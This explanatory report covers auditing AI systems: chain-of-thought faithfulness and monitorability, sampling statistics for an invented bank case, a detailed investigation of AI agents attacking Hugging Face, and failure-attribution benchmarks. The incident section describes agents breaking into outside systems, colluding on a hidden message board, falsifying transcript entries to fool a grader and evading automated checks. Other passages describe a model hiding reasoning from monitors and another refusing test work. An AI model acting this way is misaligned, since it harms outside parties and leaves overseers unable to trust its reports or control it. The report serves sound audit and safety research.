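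Asking the models for their sources did not reliably fix the problem. Gema and colleagues told them to attribute each relevant piece of information and say how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap in unrecorded adoption between tool results and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unrecorded adoption rose for user messages. The instruction did reduce unrecorded adoption for tool results in GLM 5.2 and the two DeepSeek models. A bank that adds "cite your sources" to its instructions should therefore measure the effect.

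The researchers also had GPT-5.6-Luna, another language model, look for answers that had been adapted to the user's views. They measured the probability that it would score an adapted answer higher than an unadapted one, which would be 0.5 if it were guessing. Given the question, the answer and the chain of thought, it reached 0.71 to 0.73. The chain of thought added only 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, and nothing detectable when the cue came from a tool. For GPT-4o-mini, a weaker monitor, the chain of thought added 0.02 to 0.03 in every condition.

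These experiments used personal preferences, not lending documents, and the researchers wrote the tool calls themselves. The two models that judged the texts agreed substantially, though one gave higher rates of recorded decisions throughout. Even so, the bank's memo is the type of influence that the tested models disclosed least often.

Instructions meant to keep a model on topic may make disclosure even rarer. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan, 2026) compared nudges presented as a casual aside with direct orders to follow the nudge and conceal it. Both changed the models' behaviour, but in two of four settings, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower for the casual aside. Adding instructions that a developer might realistically use to reduce off-topic bias lowered detection further, to as little as 5%, while the nudge kept its effect.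 Similarly, if a bank tells its model to "consider only the applicant's finances", the model could leave the memo out of its explanation even though the memo still influenced the decision.

### What OpenAI reports about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with its newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, states that the model's *monitorability* has fallen since GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a model's chain of thought lets an observer detect what the model is doing. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the more detailed system card, which calls the decrease "substantial" and says it appears for most output lengths. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when testers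 told it to.

OpenAI notes that its evidence comes largely from such adversarial tests and says that Astra is better behaved than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. An auditor should ask how the monitors produced those flags. If they relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the improvement could come from Astra revealing less in its chain of thought rather than behaving better. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

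Later models may reveal even less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses *looped Transformers*, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation between one written word and the next. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard.

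### Whether an unfaithful reason is still evidence

One view is that a model's stated reason is no evidence at all if it didn't determine the decision. Lanham and colleagues argue that written reasoning makes a model easier to interpret only if the reasoning is faithful. A similar concern led the designers of Faramesh, the agent-control system, to leave reasoning out of its log. Young describes a less strict position, held by Baker and colleagues, that a chain of thought can be useful to a monitor without being an exact account, as long as its content correlates with the behaviour the monitor is looking for.

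In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) offer a different defence, arguing that a forum, in Bovens's sense, judges the explanation an actor offers and not the unobservable process behind it. They propose treating an AI system as a "proxy actor" and its rationale as testimony. On this view, even a post hoc rationale reveals the model's priorities and helps an auditor trace harmful behaviour to the training data.

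Their experiment supports part of this. They trained versions of three models on everyday social norms or on self-interested inversions of those norms, then gave them 100 dilemmas about secrets and favouritism. Two researchers classified the rationales without knowing which version had produced them. Most of the original LLaMA model's rationales gave safety rules or moral principles as the reason. After training on the inverted norms, 85% gave self-interest as the reason, such as protecting a reputation. An auditor who read only the chosen actions would have missed that change. However, the Qwen model changed less, and each LLaMA percentage is based on only about 20 rationales.

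To test the argument on the bank's model, suppose its instructions include "put responsible lending first", and its rationale for refusing the applicant is "We put responsible lending first, and her existing debts would leave her too little to live on." The auditor replays the case 50 times with the debts removed, and the model still recommends refusal 39 times, compared with 40 before. Without the memo, it does so only 22 times. The auditor then restores the memo and the debts and changes the instruction to "put fairness to existing customers first." The model recommends refusal 41 times, and its rationales now mention fairness.

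In this case, the priority revealed in the rationale comes from the bank's instructions and has little to do with the refusals. An auditor who took it as the model's own priority would look for a fault in the affordability rules and overlook the memo.

The results of Nguyen and colleagues support the same conclusion. When they added an instruction that stressed honesty and fairness, every coded rationale from all three versions of LLaMA cited moral principles, even those from the version trained on self-interest. With an opposite instruction, 85% of the original model's rationales cited self-interest. They also acknowledge that a model's stated recognition of a rule didn't predict whether it followed the rule. For the LLaMA version trained on ordinary norms, one of two automated judges found that the stated rule and the action didn't match in about a quarter of responses, but the judges agreed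 only weakly on this measure.

Their appeal to Bovens is also incomplete, because the forum he describes can question an account before judging it. In CK's case, the European court likewise required an explanation of what the firm had actually done.

Their argument works better when applied to the bank. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the model is not a responsible person. The bank chose the instructions and sent the letter, so if the stated reason is false, the letter is evidence of what the bank told its customer, and the bank has to answer for it.

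### What an auditor may infer

A stated reason is usually better evidence than a missing one. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the memo changed the recommendation. In tests with similar documents, the model cites a document that changed its answer 40% of the time, and claims to have relied on one that made no difference 5% of the time. If the chain of thought cites the memo, the probability that it mattered rises to

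(0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.89.

If the chain of thought doesn't cite the memo, the probability falls only to

(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.39.

A citation therefore gives the auditor good reason to test the memo first, but a missing citation doesn't justify skipping the test. The calculation also needs rates for the bank's own model, instructions and type of document, because all three affect what a model discloses. If the bank kept only a summary or the final rationale, a missing reason is even weaker evidence.

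When a replay with the recorded model version, context and settings contradicts the stated reason, the replay is better evidence of how the system behaves, though it can't show what caused this one refusal. The auditor can report that removing the debts had almost no effect on the system's recommendations in her case, and that the bank still gave the debts as its reason. An applicant who believed the letter might spend a year paying off her card and then face nearly the same chance of refusal.

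## Auditing thousands of records, as in the Hugging Face investigation

Replaying one refusal shows how the bank's model treats one applicant. To find out whether other customers had the same problem, an auditor has to examine thousands of records, more than a small team can read. The auditor can either read a sample or run a program on every record and correct for the program's mistakes.

### Random and stratified samples

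In another invented case, the bank refused 10,000 applicants last year. Because of the repaid car loan, the auditor wonders how many of them had told the bank, in a note or an email, that a debt on file was wrong, and were refused before anyone checked.

The auditor draws 400 records at random, reads them and finds 26 such cases, or 6.5%. The 95% interval is

0.065 ± 1.96 × √(0.065 × 0.935 / 400) = 0.065 ± 0.024,

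or about 4% to 9%. The width depends on how many records the auditor reads and hardly at all on how many the bank holds, so 400 records from an archive of a million would be about as informative. But a sample of this size can easily miss rare faults, just as it can miss rare gaps in a log.

A *stratified* sample divides the records into groups and draws from each. Suppose 9,000 of the refused applicants applied online and 1,000 on paper. A random sample of 400 would include only about 40 paper applications, so the auditor draws 200 from each group instead. There are 8 cases among the online applications (4%) and 56 among the paper ones (28%). To estimate the overall share, the auditor weights each group by its real size:

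0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 28% = 6.4%.

Dividing all 64 cases by 400 would give 16%, which is too high because paper applications make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the refusals. The bank can also see from the stratified sample that it should look first at the office that handles paper forms.

### Written criteria

Before reading any records, the auditor has to write down what counts as a case. An applicant who asks "Is that loan still on there?" might be raising a dispute or just asking a question. An automatic reply might or might not count as investigating a dispute. If the auditor decides these points while reading, the count will depend on which records they read first.

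Two people should then read some of the same records separately. Suppose each marks 6% of them as cases, and they agree on 95% of the records. Two people who each marked 6% at random would already agree on about 89% (0.06² + 0.94²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this by calculating how much of the possible improvement over chance the readers achieved:

(0.95 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.56.

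That is only moderate agreement. The auditor should discuss the disagreements with both readers, rewrite the criteria and test them on new records.

### Correcting for an automated reader's errors

The auditor then gives the criteria to a language model, which reads all 10,000 records and flags 700, or 7%. On records that people have already classified, the model flags 80% of the true cases (its *sensitivity*) and clears 98% of the rest (its *specificity*).

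The flags therefore come from two sources. If *p* is the true share of cases, the model flags 80% of *p* and wrongly flags 2% of everything else, so 0.80*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*) = 0.07. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (0.07 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) ≈ 0.064,

or about 6.4%. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests.

| | True cases | Other records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
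| Flagged | 513 | 187 | 700 |
| Not flagged | 128 | 9,172 | 9,300 |
| Total | 641 | 9,359 | 10,000 |

The uncorrected figure of 7% is close to 6.4% only because the 128 missed cases partly offset the 187 false flags. If the bank sent an apology to all 700 flagged applicants, 187 of the letters would go to people who had never disputed a debt, and 128 people who had disputed one would not get a letter.

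The corrected share depends heavily on the specificity, because most records are not true cases. Suppose the auditor measured the specificity on 500 records that people had cleared, and the model flagged 10 of them. The 95% interval for the specificity is then about 96.4% to 98.9%, so the corrected share could be from 4.5% to 7.5%, even if the sensitivity is exactly right.

The formula also can't identify the 128 missed cases. The auditor can find some by reading 500 randomly chosen unflagged records, which should include about seven of them. These may show why the model missed them. If most are in Turkish, for example, the model's error rates for English records don't apply to them, and the auditor should measure error rates separately for each language.

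### What success rates can hide

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined 6,390 transcripts from its own tests and found that a summary figure can leave out a lot. Nine models from two developers, released between February 2024 and May 2025, had each attempted 71 cybersecurity puzzles ten times. The usual measure is the share of puzzles a model solved at least once, which was 55% for each developer's newest model.

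The institute's researchers first read failed attempts at ten puzzles. They then counted the messages and tool calls in every transcript, searched for telling phrases, and had another language model scan some transcripts for particular statements.

One model refused to do the work in about 30% of its attempts. In those transcripts, 95% of its messages were a form of apology for not complying, which it usually sent through the tool meant for submitting answers. It used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Because of the refusals, the institute couldn't tell whether the model lacked the skill to solve many of these puzzles, but the model's score counted every refusal as a failure. Other models stopped trying partway through and wrote long farewells. Two models hardly used their reasoning mode, even though the researchers had set it to "high".

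The researchers found much of this with simple counts. Before any language model had read the transcripts, the refusals stood out as a cluster of transcripts about 800 messages long. Scanning 90 transcripts for one statement cost only about £30, and scanning worked better on single messages than on whole transcripts. But the researchers only spot-checked the scanner's answers, so they had no error rates for a correction like the one above. They also acknowledge that they had no sampling procedure for putting limits on how common each problem was.

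### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger set of transcripts became evidence in the summer of 2026. In mid-July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had driven an intrusion into its systems from end to end, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agent system it was. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) describes how OpenAI found out that it was its own. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July.

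OpenAI then asked two outside organisations to examine how its agents had behaved: METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was published on 26 August.

The incident began with ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve that way. On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tests, intending each to work alone. But they all installed software from the same internal store, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another there.

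On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help, which became the first message on the main message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about ways to cheat. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next morning the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and others joined in, bringing the total number of agents in the attack to about 700. Many of the agents stopped running at around 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

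### What the investigators received

Three people did the work, spending six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of the computing credits OpenAI supplied. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. The data they received changed between visits.

| Visit | Transcripts | Entries from the message board | What the investigators could judge |
|---|---|---|---|
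| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then all 1.2 million | Little about whether anything was missing |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | The same | That most of the attack was missing from the transcripts |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in all | The same | That the transcripts covered nearly every agent on the board |

The 1.2 million entries were mostly fragments, because agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to fit the board. After reassembling them, the investigators counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. Counting each entry as a message would have overstated the number of messages about twentyfold.

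Before the first visit, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later.

### Testing whether the transcripts were complete

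OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Such a search finds dramatic moments but can miss agents that used other words. Wijk and colleagues used the board to check the set for gaps, as an auditor might check the bank's log against the credit bureau's list of requests. They drew 100 messages from the board at random, excluding files, and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one.

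Fifteen of the 100 messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those 15. OpenAI searched in more detail and found six. It then repeated the test with 2,000 messages, about 300 of which were clearly about the attack, and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. After this result, OpenAI gave the investigators a broader set, using a simple rule to include any ExploitGym run of the two models involved whose transcript mentioned the main board during the incident.

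The investigators sampled another 100 messages from 7 to 13 July and found the exact action that had written 93 of them. They identified the agent but not the action for six others, usually because part of the agent's transcript was missing, and could identify neither for the remaining one. Their itemised exceptions add up to one more than this, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the result. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it.

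A sample of 100 gives only rough support for those figures. With 93 successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 97%. But the second figure has some independent support, because the investigators used another method to estimate that technical resets had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity.

The test also can't reveal anything that never appeared on the board. Agents sometimes communicated elsewhere, including on an earlier board that was active five hours before the main one. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the software store, and the investigators agreed without checking closely. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators saw no successful deletions in the transcripts, but they had no transcripts from the last days before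 the copy.

The completeness of the records affected what the investigators could find. Until the third visit, they did not know that agents had falsified some entries and could not follow the large joint projects from one agent to the next. A report based on the first set of records would have left out both.

### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the missing times quickly enough. Without them, nobody could tell which agent discovered something first or which agents had copied others.

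The investigators looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by asking the computer for the date. They used these as fixed points and estimated the times of the steps in between by spacing them evenly. If an agent saw that it was 10:00 and, ten steps later, that it was 10:20, the method would allow two minutes for each step. One slow step, such as a 15-minute download, would make the estimates for the others wrong.

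To check the method, the investigators hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 such tests, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the truth and 99.8% were within five minutes, while the worst was about nine hours off. These tests make the method look better than it is, because known times tend to cluster, so a hidden time usually has close neighbours. The investigators therefore also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The ten known times among them were right to within seconds, and the ten estimates to within minutes.

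That is accurate enough to establish that agents found the credentials a day before the main attack. It is less reliable for deciding which of two agents had an idea first when they acted minutes apart. One event appeared to predate the board, and the investigators concluded they had probably misdated or misread it.

### AI systems as readers

The investigators had six days to get through 1,300 transcripts. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens each. Even at an average of only one million tokens, a person reading 300 words a minute would have needed about 27 years of full-time work to read them all.

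The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran it over the whole set of records 12 times, each time looking for a different behaviour, such as trying to deceive people or warn them. For each relevant passage, it wrote an explanation and gave a score from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model then read the highest-scoring passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote more than a thousand pages of reports. The investigators had little time to read the results of three of the 12 searches.

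The AI readers made several kinds of mistake:

- One left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.
- One invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- An early search for deception missed the falsified entries altogether.
- A classifier that sorted messages by purpose couldn't reliably separate tampering with transcripts from tampering with the test's scoring, so the investigators merged the two categories.

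GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The AI reader's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because the other agents on the board had approved it.

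GPT-5.6 Sol was also a poor choice for the analysis because about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of it. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they couldn't rule this out and weren't confident they would have noticed.

This affects some of the report's findings more than others. If an AI reader quotes a message in which one agent assigns work to another, a person can look it up. But no single message can confirm that agents hardly ever tried to hide from people, so for that finding the investigators depend on the AI reader's diligence and honesty. One search found ten possible cases of agents considering whether to alert a human. Only three to six were genuine, and none of those agents alerted anyone. The false alarms were easy to remove by reading the passages, but nobody knows how many real cases the search missed, because the investigators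 had no figure for the share of real cases it detects.

Using a model from another company would have removed the conflict of interest. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, for its own investigation, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. Changing models wouldn't have prevented the other mistakes, though. The investigators believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them, but they also say they couldn't have done a comparable investigation in the time they had without AI.

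### Entries that agents had falsified

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that the agents had falsified. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. They looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but they acknowledge that a good enough forgery might leave no trace in a transcript. They also found no case of an agent managing to change earlier entries.

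The agents' stated purpose was to fool an automated grader. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and assumed that a model would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the hidden string, but OpenAI's version of the test included no such check.

The 7% figure is probably too low, because the search missed some known cases, including one by the agent that had started the board. If the search caught 80% of the affected transcripts and flagged none wrongly, the true share would be about 9%. The investigators didn't measure what share of affected transcripts the search caught or how often it flagged transcripts wrongly.

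The choice of criteria affected estimates of the agents' intentions even more. Under a strict definition, at least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were about 50%, using a looser definition that also covered some other ways of tampering with the scoring.

Write-once storage would have kept these false entries along with the true ones. An auditor who suspects an agent of falsifying entries therefore has to compare its transcript with records the agent couldn't reach, such as the logs of the other systems it contacted.

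### What the investigation established

The table sets out the answers to the seven agreed questions and the main uncertainty in each.

| Question | Finding | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | An internal research model (about 95% of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) | A few agents may have run on other models |
| What were their instructions? | To solve ExploitGym tasks through one specified weakness only | Agents may have treated requests from other agents as instructions |
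| What happened, and in what order? | Message board on 8 July, credentials on 10 July, main attack on 11 July, lockout on 13 July | The order of events only minutes apart |
| How did the agents reason? | Most wanted information about the scoring; many recognised that the attack was outside their task | These are stated reasons, which AI readers sorted |
| Did they conceal their actions? | They often tried to evade automated checks, but seldom mentioned hiding from people | The search could have missed subtle cases |
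| Did they collaborate? | Yes, with assigned jobs and shared tools | How much the coordination helped them |
| Did ExploitGym contribute? | Yes, because impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat | Nobody could rerun the main model on solvable tasks |

The evidence is strongest for the sequence of events and the coordination between agents, because the messages show agents asking for help, dividing up work and passing on results. One agent that was running out of time handed its notes to a newer one, which then sent hundreds of assignments. Some agents took risks that could only benefit others, such as running an experiment likely to ruin their own chance of passing the test.

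The evidence about motives is weaker. GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and recorded every motive it found. Ninety-seven agents showed an interest in the scoring system, and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring system for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators didn't check these classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

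Even a perfect classification would show only what the agents wrote. Normally, investigators would next replay some runs with one change, such as telling the agents exactly how the test was scored, to see whether they still attacked. They couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident and said that even its own researchers couldn't use it.

The chains of thought are good evidence on a narrower point, that the agents as a group had not mistaken the attack for part of the test. Many agents wrote that they had no permission to attack Hugging Face and then attacked it anyway. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Another decided that the activity was malicious and did not join in.

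The investigation didn't establish how this behaviour arose in training. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training as early as May, and that they compromised more of its own systems after 13 July. Both periods fell outside the dates agreed for the investigation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the warning signs that OpenAI missed before the breach, most of which also fell outside those dates.

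On 6 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the software store, OpenAI replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased all the messages on the earlier boards. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. For the days in between, they had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing.

### Hugging Face's own record

Hugging Face had reconstructed the attack from its side a month earlier. Schneier (2026) quotes its account in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from logs that the attackers had left on a rented server they used for running code. The actions ran from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, and Hugging Face sorted them into about 6,280 groups.

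The daily totals appear in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping the test environment and setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Exploring Hugging Face's systems |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through its servers and network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Reaching its internal network and source code |
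| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, securing continued access and cleaning up |

These dates fit the investigators' timeline well. In both accounts, agents gained the use of an outside server on 9 July, activity peaked on 11 July, and the attack ended on 13 July. Hugging Face published first and used different logs, so the agreement corroborates the dates, although the investigators relied on Hugging Face's timeline for some technical details.

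The two accounts differ in ways that reflect their evidence. Hugging Face wrote of "the agent", as though there were only one. Its logs recorded commands on a shared server, where hundreds of agents could look like a single intruder. Only the transcripts and the board showed how many agents there were.

The accounts also differ on motive. Hugging Face believed that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, since many already considered their tasks impossible and believed they needed a convincing way to cheat. Hugging Face had to infer the motive from the agent's actions, and downloading private test data looks much the same under either motive. Wijk and colleagues had the agents' written reasoning, so their conclusion is better supported. But Hugging Face was at least partly right, because most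 of the agents that Wijk and colleagues classified also showed an interest in solutions or transcripts.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. The transcripts include some evidence of this. One agent held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, though it continued the attack in other ways.

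### Objections to scope, redaction and access

Critics objected to the investigation's scope. OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine and limited them to seven questions. Those questions left out how the behaviour arose, whether it was part of a wider pattern and what else the agents might have been willing to do. One critic argued that the investigators should have withdrawn when they learned that agents were already coordinating before that period.

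OpenAI told the investigators that it had chosen 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the software store that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. Those dates are reasonable for a study of the attack, but they can't support conclusions about its causes. Wijk and colleagues openly list the excluded topics and describe their answers as preliminary. Withdrawing would have left the public with only OpenAI's account. OpenAI claims in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, for example, that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident. The investigators didn't check that claim, though they thought it likely that the filters OpenAI had switched off for the tests would have blocked many of the agents' actions.

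The second objection concerns OpenAI's control over the text. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it suggested changes to structure, emphasis and tone. It also limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to 30. The private version of the report had more than 100, so the published version paraphrases many of the rest. Some critics objected to calling a report produced on these terms independent, since the investigators depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to the next incident.

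The investigators had an agreement that let them state whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they say it had not, except where they note otherwise. They also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Their candour helps readers judge the report, but readers cannot check what OpenAI removed. One critic wanted AI companies to give a neutral body the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has when it investigates a crash.

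The third objection was that three people had too little time and couldn't run the main model. METR's own standards support this objection. In July, before the work began, METR described what a thorough investigation would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Outside researchers should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, which could take weeks or months. METR and Redwood got the interviews and, eventually, nearly all the relevant transcripts, but not the main model or its training data.

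When the investigators showed that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice, raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and supplied the broader set of transcripts. The test with 100 messages had identified a specific gap, which is harder for a company to dismiss than a general request for more access.

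## Using the records to improve the system

The bank can reverse its refusal and ask the credit bureau to correct the applicant's file, perhaps within a week. That settles her case, but other customers' files also list repaid debts. To help them, the bank has to work out what kind of fault its system has, change the system and check that the change worked.

### From a finding to a verified correction

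The kind of fault determines who has to correct it. The examples below are invented.

| Fault | Example at the bank | How to confirm it | Likely correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | The bureau's file lists a repaid loan | Compare the input with its original source | Correct the source and look for similar entries |
| Missing rule | No rule covers debts that nobody has updated for months | Search the rules in force that day | Write the rule |
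| Model error | The model scores reliable borrowers too low although their inputs are right | Compare past scores with repayments | Retrain or replace the model |
| Reviewer error | An officer sees proof of repayment on the screen and confirms the refusal anyway | Check what the screen showed and ask colleagues to reassess the case | Allow more time, or improve training |
| Use outside scope | Staff score a business loan with a model built for personal loans | Compare the case with the model's documented purpose | Stop using the model for such loans |

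The applicant's case has two of these faults. The input was wrong, and the bank had no rule for entries as old as the one for her car loan.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes *MAST*, a general list of 14 kinds of failure drawn from more than 1,600 records of systems in which several AI agents work together. But a general list is unlikely to include "outdated bureau entry". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that teams derive the categories from their own records. It cites a method in which someone reads at least 100 records, notes the first thing that went wrong in each, groups the notes into five to ten themes and starts with the most frequent. The bank should also consider severity, since a rare fault can do more damage than a common one.

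The bank then turns the case into a *regression test*, a saved case with a known correct result that developers run after every change. The correct result is "check the car loan before refusing" rather than "accept", because the system had no way of knowing that she had repaid the loan. If the test required acceptance, a developer could pass it by making the system ignore old debts, and the bank would then lend to people who still owe them. A second test, with the same file but a loan that the lender confirms is unpaid, should end in refusal.

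Suppose the bank adds a rule that staff must check a debt with the lender if a refusal depends on it and its record has not been updated for 90 days. The bank should change nothing else at the same time. If it also lowered the cut-off to 540, fewer people would be wrongly refused, but nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from the new rule.

Passing the regression tests shows only that the rule works on cases its developers already knew. To measure its effect, the bank randomly assigns 2,000 new applications, half to the old procedure and half to the new one, and staff later check every refusal with the lenders. Outdated debts caused 40 wrongful refusals under the old procedure (4%) and 15 under the new one (1.5%), a difference of 2.5 percentage points with a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 3.9. Without random assignment, a before-and-after comparison could have been misleading,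 because the bureau might have improved its files that month. The bank should also count how many people had to wait for a check, and it still has to correct the 55 wrongful refusals.

### Which step was decisive

An agent can take 100 steps before it fails, and an early mistake may become visible only at the end. In an example from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a group of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12. At step 16 another agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in that table, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. A developer who looked only at step 19 would miss the original mistake, because that step correctly reported a count that was already wrong.

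*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most widely used definition of the step that caused a failure. An error in a failed run is a *decisive error* if the run would have succeeded had the action at that step been replaced with a correct one and the later steps followed from it. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause.

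Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. If a later part of the system is supposed to catch a mistake but misses it, they blame that part, because the run could still have been corrected up to that point.

The two rules can lead to different people being blamed in the loan case. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the fault lies at the moment the bank fetched the outdated file. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, it lies with the officer if checking debts was part of the officer's job, though that would be unfair if the officer's screen didn't show the debts. An organisation should choose its rule before looking at who made the mistakes.

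### How well software can find it

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When to test whether language models can find decisive errors. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The agents had tried to answer questions that often required web searches. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the agent and step at fault, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

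The researchers tested three methods with GPT-4o: reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, and repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. The best method for identifying the agent that made the error was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time. On the shorter logs, GPT-4o found the step less often than random guessing would when it read the whole log at once. On the longest logs, accuracy fell almost to zero.

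*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a broader task. A model has to find and classify 841 labelled errors in 148 records, some of them from successful runs. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and the type right 11% of the time. It scored 18% on research questions and 5% on software repairs, which produce longer records.

Results from 2026 are much better. Deng and colleagues' system, DeFA, maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps backwards and forwards through the map. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply prompted newer models. The highest scores on TRAIL come from *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5.4 judged each model call and tool call separately.

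| Benchmark and records | Method | Correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, average of short and long logs | GPT-4o, one step at a time | 14.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Who&When, short logs | GPT-5.6 Terra, simple prompt | 52.4% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Who&When, long logs | Claude Opus 4.8, simple prompt | 39.3% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Who&When, all logs | DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 52.7% | Deng and colleagues |
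| Who&When, logs of 33 to 130 steps | DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 17.2% | Deng and colleagues |
| TRAIL, research / software | Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole record | 18% / 5% | Deshpande and colleagues |
| TRAIL, research / software | GPT-5.4, whole record | 15% / 1% | Madvil and colleagues |
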